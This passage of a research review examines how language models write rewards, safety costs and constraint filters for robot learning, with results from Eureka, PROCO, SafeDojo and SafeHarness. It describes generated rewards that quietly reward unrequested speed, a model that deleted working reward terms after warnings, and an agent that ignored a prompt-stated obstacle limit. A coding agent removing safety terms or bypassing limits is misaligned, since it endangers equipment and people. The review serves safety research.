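The best policy turned the cube about one and a half times, nearly three times as far as the human-designed policy did. But the human-designed policy never dropped the cube, while some of the generated ones did. The researchers had to run all 16 policies on the hand to find the best one, and they list having no way to choose a policy before deployment as a limitation. Dropping a 46-gram cube does no harm, but testing policies this way with drinking glasses would break several of them.

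### What the generated code contains

The final cube reward, which the paper prints in full, has four parts:

reward = spin term − 3 × cube's linear speed − 0.2 × finger displacement − 5 if the cube falls

The code also declares a coefficient of −2.5 for an angular-velocity penalty but never uses it. An engineer who read only the list of constants at the top would wrongly think the reward includes this penalty. The search could not detect the error because the program still ran and the policy did well.

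The spin term differs from its description too. Ma and colleagues had asked for about 0.25 radians per second for safety, while allowing faster rotation, and they write that the policy earns no explicit reward for exceeding that speed. In the printed code, a speed ω above 0.25 earns

0.25 + (1 − e^(0.25 − ω))

The term is 0.47 at 0.5 radians per second and 0.78 at 1, so spinning faster earns more. The code caps the term at 2.5, but the formula can never exceed 1.25, so the cap has no effect. The researchers had also asked for a smooth and steady policy, but the reward has no terms for torque, joint speed or changes between commands. It couldn't penalise torque because torque isn't one of the function's inputs.

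The task score, which people wrote, gave better protection against high speeds. It stops rising at 0.25 radians per second, so a reward function couldn't gain an advantage in the search by making the hand spin the cube faster than that. Similarly, the score for walking is highest at 2 metres per second and falls to 2% of its maximum at 3 metres per second.

The walking reward instead multiplies five numbers between 0 and 1, for speed, body height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If any joint goes past its limit, the joint-limit number becomes zero, and so does the reward for that step. Multiplication avoids the need for a penalty weight, and since the reward is never negative, the robot can't gain by ending the episode early. But a violation can never reduce the total reward by more than the reward for one step, however much damage it does.

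In a third task, the walking robot had to balance on a yoga ball. Ma and colleagues told the model to put safety ahead of performance and to penalise jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors. They also warned that torque values in this simulator are large and that any torque term should have a weight near 0.00001, so people supplied the order of magnitude, which is the hardest part of writing a penalty. The final reward has no torque term. It penalises large commands and large changes between commands, and comments in the code show that the model raised both weights during the search. Safety terms therefore don't always shrink. In this case, the model may have raised them because jerky movements also make the robot fall off the ball. In the laboratory, the real robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, with a loose strap to hold it if it fell.

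### When a new reward changes the scale

An engineer who doesn't trust the language model with safety might add a hand-written force penalty, with the earlier weight of 6, to whatever task reward the model produces. If the next version of the reward measures progress in different units and multiplies every task return by ten, policy A scores 100 − 6 × 0.20 = 98.8 and policy B scores 90 − 6 × 0.02 = 89.9. Training then favours policy A, the fast one, again, as it did when a colleague doubled the task terms.

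| Task returns | A at weight 6 | B at weight 6 | C | Best policy | Weights that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 8.88 | 0 | B | 5.6 to 450 |
| Ten times larger | 98.8 | 89.9 | 0 | A | 56 to 4,500 |
| A hundred times smaller | −1.10 | −0.03 | 0 | C | 0.06 to 4.5 |

A much smaller reward causes the opposite failure because standing still has the highest return. No single weight favours B in both the second and third rows. An engineer who writes one reward can retune the weight after each change, but a Eureka search tries 400 reward functions per task, and the model can rescale any of them. In the printed example of turning an object, the revision halved the weight of the rotation term.

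A cost budget still allows the same policies, because it limits violations, not reward. With a budget of 0.10, the best mixture uses A in 44% of episodes, and the Lagrange multiplier settles at 55.6 instead of 5.56.

However, the multiplier takes longer to reach that value. Policy A now stays in use for 112 rounds instead of 12 and makes about 2,240 hard presses instead of 240. A search that trains a new policy for every candidate reward repeats this each time. In simulation, the extra rounds use only computing time, but if training stops after 100 rounds, the final policy is A. The engineer could prevent this by dividing each generated reward by the return of a fixed reference policy, so that all candidates have a similar scale.

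A budget also doesn't correct errors in the generated reward, such as the one that let policy E shove the table. Its protection holds only if the language model doesn't write the safety cost too.

### Common errors in generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why generated rewards go wrong. Most of their tasks are grid worlds where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They found two frequent errors and one rare one.

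The most damaging error was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One generated function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as a success reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. People make the same error when they reward an intermediate stage at every step, as with the arm that held on to its brick.

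The second frequent error was misreading the interface. The model confused the numbers that stand for actions, or used data fields that didn't exist. Confusing the numbers is more dangerous than using a missing field, because the code still runs. On a robot arm, the equivalent might be reading a force in the wrong units. Both mistakes disappeared from the functions the researchers evaluated once the prompt fully described every action and field. The rare error was a reward too weak to affect learning.

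Generated rewards also varied widely. On a task with a locked door, rewards written in a single attempt gave an average success rate of 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. When the researchers trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success. On a simulated two-joint reaching arm, it accounted for only about 19%, though this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few runs.

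Giving the model a list of common errors and the results of a short training run raised success on the locked-door task to 98%. Warnings about errors can also do harm. One rule warned of possible reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate was low. On simulated running robots, whose tasks have no success criterion, the rule gave this warning after every round, and the model responded by removing reward terms that had been working. The model could remove a safety term in the same way.

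Newer language models do better, but their results still vary. With a complete description of the interface, rewards that Claude Opus 5 wrote in a single attempt gave 91% success on the locked-door task and 84% on a harder one. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% and 63%. Revising the rewards raised most average success rates, but no improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the reaching arm, single-attempt rewards from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 77% success, close to the 75% of a hand-written reward. These results cover only success, so they don't show whether better models also write safer rewards.

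### Choosing among generated rewards

Because generated rewards vary so much, the method of choosing one matters as much as the model that writes them. Eureka relies on a task score written by a person. LEARN-Opt, a system by Cardenoso and Caarls, does not need one. Its language model uses a description of the robot and the task to generate three measures of success and write a program for each. The system then chooses the best reward by a vote across the three programs' results.

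They tested it with a small, cheap model on five simulated tasks, including opening a cabinet with a Franka arm. The best reward from ten complete searches usually matched or beat Eureka's, and on the cabinet task it clearly beat both Eureka's and the original reward. But averaged over the ten searches, both systems did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. Someone who runs a single search should therefore expect a worse reward than the original.

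Letting the model write the task score also removes a check on the reward. In Eureka, a misunderstanding in the generated reward lowers a score that the model didn't write. In LEARN-Opt, the same model writes both the reward and the score from the same description, so it can make the same mistake in both. Voting among three programs helps with random errors but less with an error they share. The instruction for the arm was to open the cabinet door, and nothing in it prompts the model to measure force.

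The result of a search also depends on when it compares rewards. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy several times, trained each copy briefly with a different reward, and compared the copies by a common score. The ranking of rewards was unreliable while the policy was still weak. On a simulated cabinet task, training with a task-focused reward from the start gave a peak success rate of 22% and a final rate of 2%. Starting with a reward for simple progress and then switching to the task-focused reward gave 39% and 16%. The same schedule also helped with generated rewards, but the gain varied widely between sets of rewards. Every method failed in a small cube-stacking trial.

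Early comparisons can also miss safety problems, because a policy that hasn't yet learned to reach the block almost never presses it too hard. A short trial at that stage would make a dangerous reward look as safe as a gentle one. Switching rewards during training can also change the scale of the reward, which brings back the problem with fixed penalty weights. Wu and colleagues tested whether scale explained their results and found that matching it raised peak success only from 22% to 24%.

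Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues' system, ROOT, adds video. A second model watches recordings of each trained policy and describes what looks wrong, and the search keeps a record of every reward it has tried, including failures, so it can return to an earlier version. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with the older systems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rewards in all of them. The tasks were simulated walking and running, and the table shows how accurately the robots moved their legs in the requested pattern:

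| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot (four-legged robot) | 79.6% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 86.8% |
| Canter (four-legged robot) | 0.8% | 67.8% | 1.4% | 70.5% |
| Sideways crawl (Ant) | 1.8% | 65.2% | 32.3% | 47.7% |
| Spider-like creep (Ant) | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.0% | 35.5% |

Eureka scored close to zero on three of these tasks, where the instruction described a style of movement. The comparison used one selected policy per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between searches. When the researchers removed the record of earlier attempts, ROOT's average accuracy on the last three tasks fell from 51% to 11%. It fell to 2% when they also removed the video feedback. One policy trained by ROOT also made a physical robot trot, with less abrupt joint movement than the manufacturer's controller produced.

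Video could help with manipulation by showing a flipped brick or a shoved table, although Sadikoglu and colleagues leave manipulation to future work. Video alone is not a reliable basis for judging a policy. Video models gave another system's trotting policy 3.9 out of 5 even though the policy's measured accuracy was zero. A camera also cannot measure how hard a gripper presses on a rigid block.

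### Coding agents on real robots

By 2026, language models had begun to take over parts of the robot engineer's work beyond writing rewards. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, now change the learning algorithm, the training data or the controller.

The strongest results on hardware come from NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* (2026), in which each robot station has its own coding agent. The system resets the scene, runs the policy, checks the outcome and gives the agent the logs. The agent then reads the research literature, rewrites the training code and tries again. The agent can use reinforcement learning, imitation of demonstrations or hand-coded rules. The agents' policies reached 99% success on real manipulation tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block to a target position, sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. The newsletter Import AI (2026)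 reports that larger groups of agents, such as groups of eight, found good solutions sooner. As the number of robots grew, they spent more of their time idle, waiting while agents read logs and wrote code.

The 99% is a success rate. A policy that completes 99 pushes in 100 could still press too hard in 20 of them, as policy A does, and the outcome checker would count these as successes unless it also measured force. Practice on hardware also adds a risk that Eureka avoided by training in simulation, because an agent that rewrites the training code for a real arm can damage the arm on its first attempt, whereas a bad candidate reward in Eureka could damage only a simulated robot.

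A coding agent can also write the robot's controller directly, without a reward. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code wrote a controller for the arm, looked at images from each failed attempt and rewrote the program. In simulation, the controllers succeeded in every trial on two tasks and in 91% of trials on a third, stacking cubes. The agent correctly traced the remaining failures to the gripper touching the target cube, but it didn't find a way to place the other cube without that contact.

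Kumar recognised that generated controllers might be unsafe and added three safeguards. The system first runs each new program in an isolated test environment, limits the size of every command, and returns to the last working controller if a new one fails. The command limit works at the action level and applies whatever code the agent writes. A torque penalty inside the agent's program wouldn't offer that protection, because the agent could delete it in the next revision.

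## Safety costs written or scored by models

If a language model writes the safety cost as well as the reward, a cost budget prevents damage only if the model wrote the cost function correctly. Results about constrained Markov decision processes take the cost function and the budget as given. An algorithm can provably keep the expected total cost below the budget while the robot breaks things the cost function doesn't count.

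### What a wrong cost does to the budget

Suppose a language model writes the cost for block pushing, and its code detects only 40% of hard presses. Policy A then has a measured cost of 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 per episode, below the budget of 0.10. The Lagrange multiplier falls to zero and training settles on policy A, which makes twice as many hard presses as the engineer allowed. The budget stops restricting policy A once the code misses half of the hard presses.

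The opposite error is to assign a cost of 1 to every episode in which the arm touches the block at all. Policies A and B then both incur a cost of 1 per episode. The arm gets its highest expected return within the budget, which is 1, by running policy A in one episode out of ten and standing still in the other nine.

The dangerous error is failing to flag a real violation. If a cost function flags every real violation, the true number of violations can't exceed the measured number, even if the function also flags some harmless events. A policy that stays within the budget is then at least as safe as the budget requires, though the false alarms lower its return.

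A search that picked cost functions by task score, as Eureka picks rewards, would favour functions that miss unsafe events. The function that misses 60% of hard presses allows a return of 10, while an accurate one allows at most 9.44. Generated cost code therefore needs a separate test against recorded events already labelled safe or unsafe.

### Cost code written from a description

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, built such a test into their method, PROCO. It is for offline learning, in which a policy learns from recordings without acting. Recordings often contain few violations, because operators stop a robot before it hits something. They can still contain states that break no rule yet but from which the robot can no longer avoid a violation, like a joint moving too fast to brake before its end stop. The method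 has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the robot's observations and a safety rule in plain words, and writes a function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. The prompt asks it to be "a little more conservative" and to flag states that are merely close to a violation.
2. A program tests the function on 100 unsafe samples, all of which it must flag, and on the safe recordings, of which it must flag between 10% and 30%. If the function fails, the program reports the percentages and the language model revises the code, up to ten times.
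3. Neural networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state. The program uses them to simulate small departures from the recorded behaviour, and labels the results with the generated cost.
4. A further network learns from these labels which states lead to a violation, and an existing offline algorithm uses its estimates to train the policy.

In one task, a simulated robot pushes a box across a floor. It must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch pillars. The language model needed three attempts:

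| Version | Unsafe distance to a hazard | Unsafe distance to a pillar | Safe recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2%, too few |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40%, too many |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

A comment in the first version described its rules as conservative, although the hazard distance had no margin at all.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline algorithms. The table shows results on the four pushing tasks for the algorithm that worked best with PROCO, with the safety cost first and the reward in brackets. The costs are scaled, and Xue and colleagues count any value up to 1 as safe, although their formal goal is no violations.

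| Task | Original algorithm | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 3.70 (0.34) | 0.86 (0.17) |
| Point robot, harder | 6.61 (0.27) | 0.30 (0.12) |
| Car robot, easier | 1.91 (0.42) | 0.93 (0.16) |
| Car robot, harder | 8.04 (0.39) | 0.04 (0.01) |

All four policies became safe by this standard, but they lost at least half their reward. On the last task the reward nearly vanished, so the low cost there may be little more meaningful than policy C's. On the harder point-robot task, removing the request for caution raised the cost to 3.98 and left the reward about the same. On the easier one, it made almost no difference. Testing and revising the code also lowered the cost. Across the study's 17 tasks, the average cost was 1.45 with the language model's first draft and 0.60 when the researchers allowed ten revisions.

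Another task shows that correct code can still miss violations. A simulated walking robot must not exceed a set speed. The language model wrote a function that implemented this rule with a 5% margin, but the function missed 2 of the 100 unsafe samples. The robot's observations contain only its speed at the end of each time step, and it had been moving faster during the step. The model eventually widened the margin to 15%. A program that reads a force sensor once per step can miss a brief peak in the same way, and nobody would notice without labelled examples of real violations.

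These robots had no arms, and their costs measured distance or speed, not force. On an arm, a bad cost function could also pass the percentage test. Suppose the arm is touching the block in 20% of the safe recordings. A function that flags every touch then flags all the hard presses and 20% of the safe states, so it passes both checks, and the arm learns not to touch the block. A margin on force avoids this. The block slides at about 2 newtons, so a function that flags anything above 15 newtons instead of 20 still lets the arm push it easily. But the language model would have to apply the margin to force rather than distance.

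### Costs from images

A vision-language model can score camera images directly, so nobody has to write a formula. In most driving simulators, the safety cost stays at zero until a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether image scores could give earlier warning in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, such as a statement that the car is about to hit the barrier.

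They added the scores to PPO-Lagrangian in two places. A good match with descriptions of safe driving earned a small bonus in the reward, and the average match with descriptions of danger fed into the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The simulator's collision cost and the budget of 25 did not change. The table shows how many test episodes ended in a "catastrophe", defined as a total cost more than four times the budget.

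| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | With image scores | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (light traffic, small map) | 14.0% | 32.7% | 3 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 5 |
| Hard (dense traffic, large map) | 31.6% | 19.4% | 10 |

The improvement in the hardest setting is probably real, since nine of ten matched pairs of training runs changed in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same settings, catastrophe rates shifted by about 7 to 8 percentage points. Some of the gain may also come from cars that did less. In the hardest setting, 28.6% of episodes with image scores had no safety cost and a very low return, compared with 5.2% without them. The researchers didn't find out why the scores made the easiest setting worse.

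In a separate test on a simulated race track, CLIP scores gave no early warning of collisions. The researchers compared frames from the 1 to 40 steps before a collision with other frames. A useful danger score would be higher in the pre-collision frames more than half the time. Every CLIP score they tried was higher less than half the time, so on average the scores fell as a collision approached. One weakness of this test is that none of the cars completed even the first of the track's seven stages.

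The danger scores also had almost no effect on the multiplier. They changed each update by at most 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and budget was about 15. A larger weight wouldn't have produced a warning either, because the update averages the scores over 20,000 steps, which removes any information about the order of events, even with a perfect detector.

The study didn't test manipulation, where early warning matters even more. The force on the block is zero until contact and can pass the limit a few hundredths of a second later. A single image doesn't show how fast the gripper is moving, so the last frame before contact can look the same whether the push will be gentle or hard.

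Images are more promising for visible harms. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, point out that a distance rule can't easily describe a spill, an object that topples because the arm bumped its neighbour, or a heavy item placed on a fragile one. They tested eleven vision-language models as failure detectors on simulated arm tasks. Each model received an image combining scene and wrist views, plus a sentence naming the objects the robot had to leave alone, and judged whether the robot had disturbed them. The researchers also tried short image sequences, because small displacements are hard to recognise from a single image that doesn't show where an object started.

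Tabbara and colleagues also trained a safety filter. It takes the written constraint, estimates whether a proposed command will lead to a failure, and if so replaces the command with a nearby one that it rates as safe. The filter reduced violations in simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking, and partly transferred to constraints that were not in its training data. In the basic method, a user supplies the function that defines a failure.

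### Costs predicted by a world model

*SafeDojo* predicts the cost before the robot moves. Its world model, a large video generator, takes the current image and the next eight commands for an arm and generates the frames that should follow. One network scores these frames for task success. Another estimates how likely the arm is to touch an obstacle at each step, using the world model's internal representation of the scene and the proposed commands. A vision-language-action model is then trained in the generated video, with a Lagrange multiplier balancing task success against the predicted cost.

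People still decided what to count as a violation. The contact network learned from simulated episodes, half of which included collisions, and the simulator recorded every touch of the obstacle. The network predicts contact, so the policy can practise without further collisions, even simulated ones.

The main measure was safe success, meaning the arm finished the task without touching the obstacle. With obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo reached 53.25% and SafeVLA, the strongest of the other methods, reached 45.00%. With obstacles in new places along the arm's path, SafeDojo reached 49.62% and SafeVLA 49.50%. On real Franka arms, with ten trials of each of five tasks, SafeDojo reached 70% and SafeVLA 36%.

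SafeDojo's gain over SafeVLA in simulation came mostly from finishing more tasks. On average across the published results for the 16 tasks with familiar obstacle positions, task success was 64.50% for SafeDojo and 54.25% for SafeVLA. SafeDojo avoided collisions in 72.75% of episodes and SafeVLA in 71.25%. A barrier-function filter avoided collisions more often than either, in 81.5% of episodes, but finished only 32% of the tasks.

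The predicted cost is also hard to relate to real collisions. SafeDojo averages the 16 highest contact probabilities in an episode and keeps that average below a budget of 0.2. The study reports the final value for only one task. It was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the arm still hit the obstacle in 28% of test episodes. The researchers acknowledge that meeting this budget doesn't show that the robot meets the real constraint.

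The multiplier still needed a well-chosen starting weight, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for it to recover from a bad one. On that task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The training labels also record only whether contact occurred, so the cost treats a light brush and a hard blow the same.

### From a sentence to a limit on commands

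Language models can also supply limits that a program enforces on every command. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, give the example of an arm carrying a cup of water across a table with a laptop on it. A collision limit would let the cup pass 20 centimetres above the laptop, where a spill would ruin it. Their system works as follows:

1. Cameras build a three-dimensional map of the scene, and a vision model labels each object.
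2. For each object, a language model receives its name and the name of whatever the arm is holding. It answers which positions are unsafe, whether the arm should approach with caution, and whether it may rotate what it holds. For the cup and the laptop, it answers "above", caution, and restricted rotation.
3. A program fits a smooth shape around the laptop and extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach. It defines a barrier function that is zero on the surface of this shape and positive outside it.
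4. A filter changes any command that would take the gripper into the shape. It enforces ordinary limits on collisions at the same time, and a request for caution lowers the permitted approach speed.

The arm may pass over the laptop if it is holding a dry sponge. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real arm in a kitchen, controlled either by a person or by policies learned from demonstrations.

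The barrier function's guarantee has the same limitation as the budget's. An arm that starts outside the forbidden shape and follows its commands stays outside it, but the shape exists only if the vision model recognised the laptop and the language model identified water as a hazard to it. The vision model labels objects from a fixed list of categories, so a device that isn't on the list gets the name of something similar, and the language model then reasons about the wrong object.

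A fixed template makes such limits easier for a person to check. In Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), *From Words to Safety*, a language model translates instructions for a mobile robot into five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, and maximum speeds for driving and turning. For example, "Be quiet around the bed" becomes a distance and a speed. The system asks for clarification if an instruction is ambiguous. The template has no field for force, so someone would have to add one before it could express a rule about pressing gently. The filter checks only a random sample of possible movements, and only a short way ahead, so Feng and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

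Enforcing a safety limit with a program can work better than stating it in a prompt. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent built on GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated arm and told it in a prompt not to touch an obstacle. The agent mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning but avoided it in only 34.4% of episodes. The researchers then added a check outside the language model. It rejects any route that brings the gripper or the object it holds within 12 centimetres of the obstacle, or less than 5 centimetres above it, and makes the agent plan again. With this check and a similar rule for choosing where to grasp, the agent avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of episodes, and its task success rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. On a real arm, with the older GPT-5.5, avoidance rose from 45.0% to 82.5%.

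The new tools both blocked bad routes and helped the agent plan, so not all of the gain comes from enforcement. Greater capability didn't make the agent safer, however. With the obstacle close to the target, a library of stored skills raised the GPT-6 Astra agent's success from 36.9% to 56.9% but cut its avoidance from 50.6% to 19.4%. The agent replayed movements that had worked in scenes without obstacles.

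### Which limits to leave to people

The best argument for letting models choose safety costs is that people forget things. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that a language model can use its broad knowledge of the world to include aspects of a task that an engineer would overlook. Their paper is about teams of robots, and it proposes experiments but reports none. The example of the cup and the laptop is better evidence, since an engineer who had limited force, speed and collisions might well not have thought of water. If a new object appeared on the table every day, no engineer could keep the list of safety costs up to date by hand.

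The argument is weaker for numerical limits. A model can identify raspberries as fragile without being able to say how many newtons crush one, and the ISO limits for contact with people come from measurements, not general knowledge. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues note that current models misinterpret limits on force, location and tolerance in physically complex tasks, and that there is little data on contact failures and near misses to help them improve. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write a plausible but unsafe reward, and that the same sentence can produce very different code. They suggest restricting generated code to safe templates, testing it in simulation and requiring human approval where safety is critical.

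It seems safer to let a language model add limits but never remove or loosen the ones people set. The filters of Brunke and colleagues and Feng and colleagues work this way, forbidding everything the fixed collision limits forbid, plus whatever the language model names. If the model names a hazard that doesn't exist, the robot takes a detour or fails to finish. If it misses a real one, the robot is as safe as it would have been without the model. The main exception is when an unnecessary limit from the model conflicts with a real one and leaves the filter with no permitted command, so engineers should give the human-set limits priority.

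In a mixed design for block pushing, a language model could write the task reward and revise it without limit. An engineer would write the safety cost, 1 for each press above 20 newtons, and set the budget at 0.10. A low-level compliant controller with a fixed maximum stiffness would limit how hard the arm can press, whatever the policy commands. The language model could propose further forbidden regions, such as the space above a laptop, but it couldn't edit the cost, the budget or the controller.

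Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. DrEureka trained policies in simulation with generated rewards and then ran them on real robots. A motor cut-off that was not part of the reward stopped many of the dangerous policies. SafeVLA trained a policy with human-defined costs and a budget, mostly in simulation. Brunke and colleagues applied limits named by a model alongside fixed limits on a real arm, but with already trained policies.

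Tetteh and Fleming's driving study comes closest to testing a model-shaped reward together with a human-set cost. In the easiest setting, catastrophes more than doubled with the image scores, although the cost and the budget stayed the same. A Lagrangian method only pushes the cost towards the budget, so a change in the reward can still make the final policy less safe. This is a reason to keep the controller's force limit as well as the budget.

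None of these studies trains a physical arm using a generated reward together with a human-set budget on contact force and a limit on every command. A useful trial would count hard presses throughout training and repeat the count each time the language model rewrote the reward.
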